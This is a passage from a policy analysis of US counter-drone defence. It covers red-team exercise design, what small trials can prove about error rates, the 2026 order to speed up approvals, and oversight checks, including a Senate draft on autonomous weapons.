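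The nearest public example of a red team is from the 2025 Falcon Peak exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Soldiers from the 10th Special Forces Group played the adversary and flew drones in realistic attack patterns, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US military exercise focuses on defeating small drones*. Over several days Northcom ran hundreds of incursions, some with several drones or with navigation that emitted no signal. Its deputy test director told Breaking Defense that the defenders "were successful in some, not successful in others". The soldiers were trying to get past the defence, but a red team looking for escalation risks would also try to trick it into firing when it shouldn't.

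The laser test at White Sands in March 2026 came closer to that because testers checked whether the laser would hold fire near aircraft, but they checked only this one safeguard against one danger.

There is less public evidence of exercises that test decision-making. In spring 2025 Northcom practised authorising and sending its portable kit to a base in Arizona after a simulated incursion, as Ingle described in *Desert Peak tests fly-away kit authorization, deployment processes*. Later that year soldiers and local police dealt with simulated drones at Fort McNair in Washington. Ngo (2025), in *Interagency Senior Leaders Met to Discuss Tactics on Advancing Counter UAS Efforts*, concluded that agencies need clear lines of command and must share information in real time. Both exercises were worth doing, but neither account mentions officials having to handle a mistaken shot, a false public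 statement or a call from a foreign government. Officials may have practised for these situations in secret. Academic wargames have covered some of them, but with players who don't hold the relevant jobs.

### What 30 clean tries can prove

Suppose a system makes 30 engagement decisions in a trial and none is wrong. These figures are hypothetical and are not results from Falcon Peak.

If the true rate of wrong engagements is *p*, and the tries are independent and made under the same conditions, the chance of *n* clean tries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 tries and a true rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. A system that made a mistake almost one time in ten would therefore still get through the trial cleanly one time in 20. Statisticians call 9.5% the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the general formula is

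*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tries, all without a wrong engagement | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answers. One mistake in 30 tries would raise the upper limit to about 15%.

A few dozen tries can't establish that an error is rare, although the true rate may be much lower than the limit, and a sensible evaluator would also use what engineers know about the design. Northcom's commander has said that drones intrude on US military installations once or twice a day, according to the head of an analytics company quoted in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026). Somebody therefore has to decide whether to act roughly 365 to 730 times a year. At an error rate of 1% per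 decision, there would be about four to seven wrong engagements a year.

Even the figure of 30 may be too high, because intercepts of target drones measure only how often a system hits a drone. If everything in the sky is a target, the crew can't shoot the wrong kind of thing, however careless they are, so the trial provides no tries for measuring wrong engagements. To measure them, the organisers have to send up harmless objects and count how often the crew or software fires at them. Farmer said that Northcom wants technology that distinguishes hostile drones from hobbyists' drones, so some harmless ones may have flown at Yuma, but the public accounts give no count.

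Pooling the vendors' results doesn't help much, since one company's clean record isn't evidence about another's interceptor. It could help with Lattice, which they all used. If 12 vendors had 30 tries each and Lattice never swapped two identities, the upper limit on swaps would be 0.8% per try, but only in skies as empty as Yuma's.

Another difficulty is that companies may change their systems during a trial. Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Hicks told Emery that vendors at Yuma could "crack the issues very quickly", which is one of the best reasons to hold such an event. But if engineers change the targeting software after the twentieth of thirty tries, only the last ten test the new version.

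No agency will fly 2,995 live intercepts for each version of each system. It would be cheaper to connect the software to sensors over a real city, with no weapon attached, and record every object it would have fired at. If 1,000 harmless objects passed each week, a month would provide more evidence about false alarms than years of Falcon Peak exercises. Investigators would have to identify each object afterwards. This method also can't show how a person behaves with a loaded weapon, or who has the authority to stop an engagement.

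### A red team for escalation

A red team chooses the situations most likely to cause an error. It doesn't need thousands of tries, because it isn't estimating how often errors occur. A single failure shows that a dangerous sequence of events is possible, but not how often a crew would encounter it in ordinary service.

A useful exercise would have a counter-drone crew on a range and officials in a separate room, receiving only the information they would get in a real emergency. The crew would use their normal screens and commands, but the shots would be simulated, so organisers could surprise people without endangering anyone. The seven situations proposed below come largely from the accidents and rules in earlier sections.

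| What the red team does | Rule or design feature under test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sends decoys and a foil balloon alongside one armed drone | Identification, and keeping destructive force as a last resort | The crew fires at the balloon, or wastes its interceptors and misses the armed drone |
| Flies another agency's drone without telling the crew | Sharing of flight plans, and checks on ownership | The crew fires before asking the other agencies |
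| Sends a medical helicopter towards the target after launch | The abort control and protected zones | The interceptor or beam comes closer than a distance set beforehand |
| Broadcasts an airliner's identity from an attacking drone, and silences a harmless aircraft | The laser's automatic shut-off, and the rule that a missing reply doesn't prove hostility | The attacker gets through because the crew has no other method, or the crew fires at the silent aircraft |
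| Cuts the crew's link to headquarters, then its link to Lattice | Standing orders for an isolated crew, and how the weapon behaves without fresh data | Anyone fires without authority, or the weapon pursues an out-of-date track |
| Has police order a hold while the base commander orders a shot | The rule on who decides, and the reach of a ceasefire order | The crew fires after the hold, or nobody settles the question before the drone arrives |
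| Tells officials that a foreign state has sent the drones | The evidence required before blaming or striking another country | Officials accuse that state or order retaliation before checking their own launch records |

A large drone could transmit a helicopter's identity signal, or software could add a helicopter to the crew's screens, so no real helicopter would have to fly near a weapon. A simulated helicopter tests the abort procedure well enough, but it wouldn't show whether an interceptor's seeker would lock onto a real helicopter's hot engine instead of a small drone.

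Exercises need to test both whether an attacker can hide behind a false airliner signal and whether a crew might mistake a real airliner's signal for a false one. Engineers could reduce the first danger by letting the crew override the shut-off, but a crew that grows used to overriding it may do so when the airliner is real. If an exercise tested only one of these dangers, a change that made the other worse would look like an improvement.

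The stadium example could serve as the script for an exercise on conflicting orders. If an unpublished document settles which agency decides, the players should be able to find the answer in the few minutes available. Vincent quotes Steve Willoughby, a Homeland Security official who considers economic harm, such as a drone closing a runway, as great a risk as deaths. A base commander might well weigh the two differently, so the players could disagree about what is at stake as well as who is in charge.

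The false report of a foreign attack is the most important of the seven for escalation, and it would take the most care to stage. Someone should play the accused government and have a working telephone number, so that the organisers can see whether any official calls. The organisers could release the crew's launch records after half an hour and measure how long the records take to reach the person drafting the public statement. The mistaken public accounts after the El Paso and Wyryki incidents would both make realistic scripts.

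Real accidents, including the loss of the Tornado, usually involved a combination of problems, so the red team should combine situations too. The seven situations make 21 pairs. Running each pair ten times, at 20 minutes a run, would take 70 hours, which would fit into a month-long event like the one at Yuma. Officials wouldn't need to attend every run.

The red team must also mount plenty of real attacks and score the ones that get through. Otherwise a crew could pass by never firing. But too many attacks would teach crews to fire too readily. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told Vincent that agencies are preparing a plan for "the worst possible utilization of a drone", including explosives and chemical weapons. They should prepare for that, but a crew that trains only on the worst case may mistake a lost hobby drone for it. Exercises should therefore include long stretches in which nothing dangerous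 happens, even though these would be dull and expensive, because most of the job is like that.

### Scripts, secrecy and findings that nobody has to act on

Live-fire trials have to follow a script. At Dugway the teams will fire in "planned test scenarios", and range staff need to know where each beam might go. Participants also know roughly when drones are coming. Simulating the shots removes much of the safety problem, but a crew that has travelled to an exercise still expects something to happen. Unannounced drills on a working base would be better, provided that the weapon was physically disconnected and that the FAA and the neighbours knew about the drills.

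Officials are harder to test than crews. A cabinet secretary may send a deputy, and participants who know that an accusation is fictional risk little by waiting to make it. Their restraint in an exercise is therefore only weak evidence that officials would hold back in a real crisis. A hasty accusation would be stronger evidence of a problem, because they would have made it without pressure from voters or the media.

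Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of decoys that fooled the system would help an attacker. But Northcom could still publish how many harmless objects it flew and how many the crews fired at, without describing them. JIATF-401's common standards make test data available to all the armed services and to other agencies in the task force. That will help them avoid each other's mistakes, but it doesn't help pilots or neighbouring governments. Even inside the military, the evidence from real incidents may be poor. Air Force staff told the analytics company that, on deployments as recent as 2025, they had logged drone sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a slide for their commander each day.

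An exercise can also reveal a serious fault that then goes unfixed for years, as happened with friend-or-foe identification before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None of the public descriptions of Falcon Peak mentions a requirement to fix faults before buying or using a system, and the Pentagon has since cut the budget of the office that oversees operational tests. The promise of immediate purchase orders at Dugway adds pressure to proceed quickly.

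The Pentagon could, on its own, adopt a rule that keeps a weapon's automatic mode locked until the crew has passed every scenario it previously failed. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) noted that Congress ordered the year-long laser and microwave trial through the 2026 defence act, so it could also require the final report to count wrong engagements and near misses at each base. If Fort Bliss remains a trial site, some of those figures would come from the crowded airspace where CBP apparently fired at a balloon.

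## The 2026 order to speed up counter-drone approvals, and the checks on it

On 28 September 2026, around the time Falcon Peak 26.2 ended in Arizona, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering Pentagon officials to approve counter-drone systems faster. The Pentagon released it on 2 October, and Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The order covers getting equipment to a base and switching it on. It doesn't change when a crew may fire, but it shortens reviews that can find faults before anyone relies on the weapon, so it could affect how often crews fire at the wrong target.

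### Four barriers

Newsroom America carried the Pentagon's own summary of the order as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). It names four approvals that have held systems up:

| Approval | What reviewers look at | What the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Whether software is secure enough for military networks | One Pentagon-wide process, cutting months to days or weeks for tested systems |
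| Radio spectrum | Whether a radar or jammer will disturb other users | Officials must recommend ways to speed up requests |
| Weapons safety | Whether the weapon endangers its crew or people nearby | No second review for equipment already cleared in the same set-up and role, unless "a material change creates a new risk" |
| Legal review | Whether the weapon is lawful | Generally finished within 10 days of receiving the necessary information |

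An "authority to operate" does not grant permission to shoot. Radio spectrum is the barrier Hegseth can do least about. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that some spectrum requests go to bodies that several departments share, so the order asks the Pentagon's chief information officer for recommendations within 30 days. The Pentagon is also backing AI-driven software to coordinate and authorise government radio use, which may eventually handle part of this approval.

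For every approval, officials must also treat delay as an operational risk and use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. They should use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing supports a "low or manageable risk". Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to JIATF-401. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. This puts pressure on the official, but the summary doesn't include a rule that silence counts as approval.

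Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected copy tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". JIATF-401's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, had already used the phrase in the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, saying "I want to think about the risk of inaction".

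The corrections mostly concern lawyers' roles. The first version gave a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems a role in coordinating legal support. The new one removes that post and has the armed services and other Pentagon bodies send finished legal reviews to the general counsel's office through JIATF-401's legal adviser. It also drops a line that had the deputy help coordinate "a fielding review". According to a footnote, the changes remove references to the deputy, so the fielding review may well survive without the deputy's help, but the Pentagon didn't immediately answer Vincent's questions about it.

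The order doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone systems, including those under section 130i. A base must still be covered, and its commander must still identify a threat. The summary also rules out breaking the law or compromising public safety. The four barriers don't include the senior review of autonomous weapons, from which many base defences are exempt.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General had found serious problems with the old process. Its report *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in January 2026, drew on visits to ten sites and interviews with officials from 31 Pentagon organisations. It identified more than 20 policies, manuals and checklists on counter-drone systems. Most were secret, and some contradicted each other.

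A 2020 policy required officials to buy a system, field it, test it in operational conditions, and coordinate with the FAA and the FCC before they could apply for permission to use it. Each armed service had its own paperwork and layers of approval. A large percentage of bases had no operational approval to use counter-drone systems. Every base kept the right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so the lack of approval mattered most for drones that were watching or loitering.

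At a Navy shipbuilding office in Newport News, Virginia, even covered status didn't help. The guards there were contractors, and section 130i didn't let contractors run the equipment. (The December 2025 guidance has since opened the job to them.)

A series of wargames by an Army office and RAND led to similar conclusions about conflicting policies, according to Military Times (2026). The Pentagon responded that it had already changed its guidance in December, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. But that guidance dealt mainly with what commanders may do about a drone. The October order deals more directly with the slow applications, and reusing test data is a sensible response to a rule that made every base buy equipment before seeking approval.

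Figures on incursions over American bases are less solid than the evidence on paperwork:

| Period | Number | What officials counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to October 2024 | More than 600 | Incursions |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | About 230 | Incursions |
| 2024 | 350 | Detections, at 100 bases |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | About 420 | Incursions |

The two yearly incursion counts, which Breaking Defense and The War Zone both obtained from Northcom, show a rise of 82%. General Gregory Guillot, who commands Northcom and NORAD, said he didn't know whether the problem was worse or more sensors were looking. Either is possible. If 920 drones had flown over bases in each year, and sensors had caught a quarter of them in the first and 46% in the second, the count would have risen by about the same amount. (The 920 is invented.)

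The figure of 350 comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Top Northcom, NORAD Officer Highlights Trio of Homeland Security Concerns*. That averages three or four drones a year at each affected base, or one about every 15 weeks. If counter-drone systems arrived seven months sooner, they would face about two extra drones at an average affected base, and about 200 across all 100 bases.

Most of those drones would probably belong to hobbyists. Guillot said so in Breaking Defense's *Hundreds of drone incursions reported at military installations over past few years*, and added that he had seen no evidence of a concerted campaign by an adversary. The value of faster approvals depends on how many of the others are dangerous, and outsiders can't tell, because the detailed tallies are largely classified or unresolved, as Vincent noted in December 2026. Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport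 fleet, wants software to sort drone operators into "careless, clueless, or criminal". It used to send its detections to another agency and wait two months for slides that were already out of date, a delay the four reforms wouldn't have shortened.

Slow approvals only partly explain what happened during the 2023 incursions at Langley, the usual example of the consequences of being unprepared. Guillot said in The War Zone's *Here's What NORAD's Commander Just Told Us* that Northcom had neither the responsibility nor the authority to act, because each service protected its own bases, and that NORAD's role was limited to attacks "of national consequence". Faster safety reviews would not have made either command responsible for responding.

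A February 2026 incident provides a better argument for speed. In the first hours of the US war with Iran, a Northcom team used its portable kit to defeat one or more small drones over a strategic US base, according to Guillot's written testimony (Army Times, 2026). The team had qualified for real missions months earlier. If it had still been waiting for approvals, the base might have had nothing to use against the drones. Guillot didn't identify the base, and the Army Times report doesn't establish who was flying the drones.

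Officials also cite attacks abroad. *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026) reports that Iranian missiles and drones destroyed Navy facilities in Bahrain on 28 February, and that two government officials said the fear now extends to bases at home. Turse also calls the Pentagon "notorious for inflating threats" to get money, though the officials insisted that the worry was real. A missile and drone attack on Bahrain is weak evidence about hobby-sized drones in Virginia, but it explains why nobody in the Pentagon wants to be blamed for delaying a defence.

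Faster approval can also make a weapon safer, because a program that confuses helicopters with drones stays in use until the corrected version is approved. The Navy cruiser that shot down one of the Navy's own jets in 2024 had known faults in its identification equipment for weeks. There is also little reason to delay cameras and microphones, which can't shoot down an aircraft and may help prevent a mistaken shootdown. The order would have been better if it had given sensors and safety fixes faster approval than interceptors.

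### What it now costs to refuse

Before the order, a reviewer risked almost nothing by delaying a request. If a drone got through months later, nobody would blame the lawyer or safety engineer who had asked for one more test, but if an approved weapon hit the wrong aircraft, the reviewer's signature would be on the file. Almost any doubt was therefore a reason to wait, and Hegseth is right that this was a bad arrangement.

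The new arrangement may lean too far the other way. Suppose a reviewer compares the blame for approving a weapon that later has a serious accident with the trouble of refusing it. If the blame would be 100 times as unpleasant as the trouble, the reviewer refuses whenever the chance of such an accident is above 1%. Now make refusing five times as troublesome, with a written justification to JIATF-401 and perhaps a call from the secretary's office. The reviewer now refuses only when the chance is above 5%. The weapon is exactly as dangerous as before. (These numbers are invented, and real reviewers also have consciences.)

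Public accounts of the order describe no matching report for approvals. Reviewers presumably still sign the usual safety documents, but they don't have to tell JIATF-401 what risk they accepted, or label it a "risk of action". Blame for a bad approval may also come years later, after the officer who gave it has moved to another post.

Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, the task force's spokesperson, said the aim was to remove barriers to "lawful, safe, and effective" operations. The order is only two months old, and nobody has shown that it has led a reviewer to approve something unsafe. The problem is that the Pentagon can easily count refusals and late answers, but will find it much harder to count approvals that should have been refused.

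Written refusals let a base commander see what to fix. If a weapon later fails, investigators can check whether somebody warned about it, as an FAA lawyer did before the firing near El Paso. JIATF-401 could also notice if several bases refused the same jammer for the same reason. But the task force's main job is to get counter-drone equipment into service, so it isn't the ideal recipient for objections. Sending a copy to the inspector general or the test office would take little effort.

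The simplest fix would be a single form for every decision, approval or refusal, on which the reviewer states both the risk of acting and the risk of waiting. Approvals would take a little longer, but the next base could rely on a written account of the risks rather than just a signature.

The 10-day limit for a legal review starts only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so a cautious lawyer can delay the start by asking for more, and a commander can object that the lawyer already had enough. Ten days should be plenty for a jammer that another service has already reviewed, but it is short for an interceptor that selects its own targets. The lawyer has to understand how the software distinguishes targets from everything else, and may need tests that nobody has run. The word "generally" allows exceptions to the 30-day deadline, but people may see them as delays.

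### Old test data at a new base

Some test results, such as a warhead's blast radius or a laser's power, apply as well in Texas as in Virginia. Error rates measured at one site are a poor guide to those at another because they depend on what is in the sky.

Suppose that testers at a desert range find that a system wrongly flags 1% of birds and 20% of hobby drones as hostile. At the range, nine harmless objects in ten are birds. At a base beside a city park, half are hobby drones. (The figures are invented.)

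| Harmless object | Wrongly flagged | Share at the range | Share at the new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Hobby drones | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.9% | 10.5% |

The overall error rate more than triples even though the system itself is unchanged, because moving it changes every type's share of the harmless objects. The overall rate is the sum of *wf* over all types, where *w* is the share of harmless objects of one type and *f* is the rate at which the system wrongly flags that type.

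This partly helps the order, because the new base doesn't need to repeat the whole test. It can take the error rate for each type of object from the old test, count what flies past its own fence for a few weeks, and work out the new overall rate. That works only if the testers recorded results by type. If they reported only the overall 2.9%, the figure would be useless at the park and would mislead anyone who relied on it there.

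A base has no error rate to reuse for an object that the first test didn't include, such as a police helicopter if none flew at the desert range. Weather and buildings can also change error rates, since a camera that recognises a bird against a clear sky may not recognise one against a tower block. A base should therefore run at least a short trial on its own site, with the weapon disconnected, before using an automatic mode.

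It is unclear whether the order requires this. The order doesn't require a repeat safety review for the same "use case", but the summary doesn't define the term. It could mean "defending a base against small drones", which would be the same for every base in the country, or it could include the surroundings, which would make a city base and a desert base different cases. The directive on autonomous weapons treats a change of surroundings as a possible reason for a new senior review, and the Pentagon could adopt that reading here with one sentence.

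Interim approvals could help. A base could use a system for, say, 90 days with a person selecting every target, and then show how often the software had been wrong. The summary includes no maximum length for these approvals and no requirement for evidence at renewal, so officials could make one effectively permanent by repeatedly renewing it, with less paperwork than a permanent approval would need.

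### Who decides what a material change is

The summary doesn't specify who decides whether a software update is a material change. It could be the service that owns the weapon, whose safety office knows the weapon best but whose commanders want it. It could also be the manufacturer, which wrote the update, or JIATF-401, which must "synchronize" weapons safety reviews with the office that manages unmanned systems. Different services could reach different answers about identical software, which was one of the inspector general's complaints about the old process.

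The summary's wording also requires a change to be material and to create "a new risk". Read strictly, this wording might exclude an update that doubled the rate at which a system confused balloons with drones, because the system already confused them. That result would be perverse and is probably unintended. The requirement is also circular, because a large part of a safety review's purpose is to find out whether an update creates a new risk.

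A routine comparison could settle most cases in hours. Suppose engineers keep sensor recordings of 10,000 harmless objects. The approved version of the software flags 200 of them as drones, and the update flags 190. The old version also flagged 150 of those 190, but the other 40 are all helicopters that it had correctly ignored. A reviewer who looked only at the total would approve the update, even though it introduces a far worse error.

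Engineers should also compare each update with the last version that reviewers examined, not just with the previous one. If ten updates each raised false alarms by 10%, no single update would look important, but together they would raise a false-alarm rate of 2% to 5.2%.

The person who decides should not be accountable for the delivery schedule. The Pentagon's reorganisation this year makes such a person harder to find.

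### One manager for buying, safety and testing

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the Deputy Defense Secretary and directs most of the Pentagon's work on drones, autonomy software and counter-drone systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts JIATF-401's programmes and funding under the manager's oversight. Existing major acquisition programmes stay outside the manager's direct control.

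The manager runs procurement of these systems, sets their safety certification standards, oversees their operational testing and decides when they are ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. Giving one official the power to stop a bad interceptor across all the services is an improvement, because several officials had each assumed that someone else would do it. But the same official is also responsible for getting systems to the troops, and the memorandum's message to the rest of the Pentagon is that "speed of execution is paramount".

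The manager also contributes to the performance evaluations of staff lent by other offices, who could include safety engineers, and decides what information about these systems is classified. Heads of other Pentagon organisations must coordinate with the manager before they discuss the testing of unmanned systems with Congress. These smaller powers may give the manager influence over the people and information needed to scrutinise the programme, though a large programme does need somebody in charge.

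An executive board advises and directs the manager. Its named members include three of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, is not among them, but would be best placed to ask how Mexico might react to a stray interceptor. The under secretary still leads on policy but must coordinate anything on unmanned systems with the manager. The deputy secretary could add a seat to the board.

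The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may move responsibility again. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described Hegseth's plan to move buying decisions closer to frontline units. The Pentagon planned to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo Vincent obtained. No public document yet establishes whether the command would take over safety standards or testing from the portfolio manager. If it did, the people who certify a weapon could be much closer organisationally to the units that want it.

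### The checks outside the approval chain

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Assess danger to aircraft and close airspace | Can't stop another department from using a weapon |
| Inspector general | Investigate and recommend | Can't block an approval |
| Government Accountability Office | Audit for Congress | Can't block an approval |
| Congress | Change the law or withhold money | Slow, and depends on what the Pentagon tells it |
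| Operational test office | Judge independently whether weapons work | Faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds |

The FAA is the only one of the five that routinely reviews a particular system before a base switches it on. The five departments' November agreement includes a process for evaluating technologies before deployment (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*). As in the April laser agreement, the FAA's part concerns danger to aircraft, not misidentification.

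The inspector general's blunt and useful January advisory made only one recommendation, that the Pentagon write a single consolidated policy with clear responsibilities, rules on which bases are covered and a standard application. The Army Secretary, replying for Hegseth, agreed. Speeding up approvals is a fair response to the findings, but the evaluators were looking for reasons why bases couldn't defend themselves, not for mistaken shots.

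In April 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced a second evaluation, which would examine how well the services followed JIATF-401's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. On 8 June it changed the subject. The evaluators will instead look for gaps in how well the systems work together, according to the office's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

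The notice gives no reason for the change, though the April announcement had said the objective might be revised. Interoperability matters because every screen has to show which drones are friendly. But an evaluation of testing and use would have been under way when the October order came out, and could have compared approvals before and after it. No announced audit appears to be doing that. The joint investigation of the Texas laser incidents that Senator Tammy Duckworth requested would examine some of the same issues, if the inspectors general took it up.

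The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do the comparison instead. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a review of the order, which was then only two months old. A good audit would examine a random sample of approvals as well as the refusals that JIATF-401 has on file, because refusals alone can't show whether reviewers were too lenient, only whether they were too strict.

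Of the checks on the order, the Pentagon's operational test office has the most relevant skills. Arms Control Today describes the cut to the office's budget as a proposal in the Pentagon's request to Congress, so Congress could still restore the money. The cut is poorly timed because faster approvals mean that bases will receive more systems, and more versions of each, with short test records. The memorandum that gave the portfolio manager oversight of operational testing doesn't mention the test office.

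### The Senate committee's proposed rules

A proposal in Congress would fill some of these gaps. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, which mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The rules urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such weapons.

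As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the rules have become law. After committee approval, the full Senate and the House must still agree on one text and the president must sign it, and negotiators often drop provisions along the way. Last year's defence bill became law on 18 December, so this one could still change quickly.

The draft would turn the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary couldn't remove it by rewriting a directive. It would also require that people can supervise a system, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control if something fails. An interceptor that selects its own targets could meet those requirements without an operator approving each shot, provided that somebody is watching and can stop it. If "intervention" has to be possible after launch, an interceptor that nobody can recall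 would need a redesign.

A system would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. After the shot near El Paso, it wasn't publicly clear whether a person or a program had first identified the balloon as a drone, and such a record would settle that kind of question. It could also shorten how long officials blame a foreign country for their own side's mistake, but only if someone promptly sends it to whoever is drafting the statement, and the reported text sets no deadline for sending it.

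The most valuable item may be a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they reveal a change much sooner. Suppose crews across the country average one mistaken shot and 30 near misses a year, and a bad update doubles both. Two mistaken shots the next year would prove little, because that many or more would happen by chance about one year in four. Sixty near misses would be very hard to explain by chance. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

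The October order also makes JIATF-401 a repository for technical data, hazard assessments, safety measures and threat intelligence. Together with the written denials, this will give the Pentagon a good record of what its systems can do and who delayed them. The Senate's version would add a record of what went wrong, the information officials need most when deciding whether an update is material or whether a desert test applies to a city.

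The draft would make the operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work "in realistic operational environments". If Congress passed the rules and accepted the budget request, the office would have more work while its funding fell to a third of its current level.

The rules would also bind only the Pentagon, so Homeland Security or the police could have a near miss with the same interceptor and never report it. Even inside the Pentagon, a repository for failures of autonomous systems might leave out cases in which the equipment worked but a person chose the wrong target, as soldiers did at Fort Hancock. Most of what is known so far about mistaken shots at home comes from such cases, and software may well repeat the error a crew made with a hand-aimed laser.
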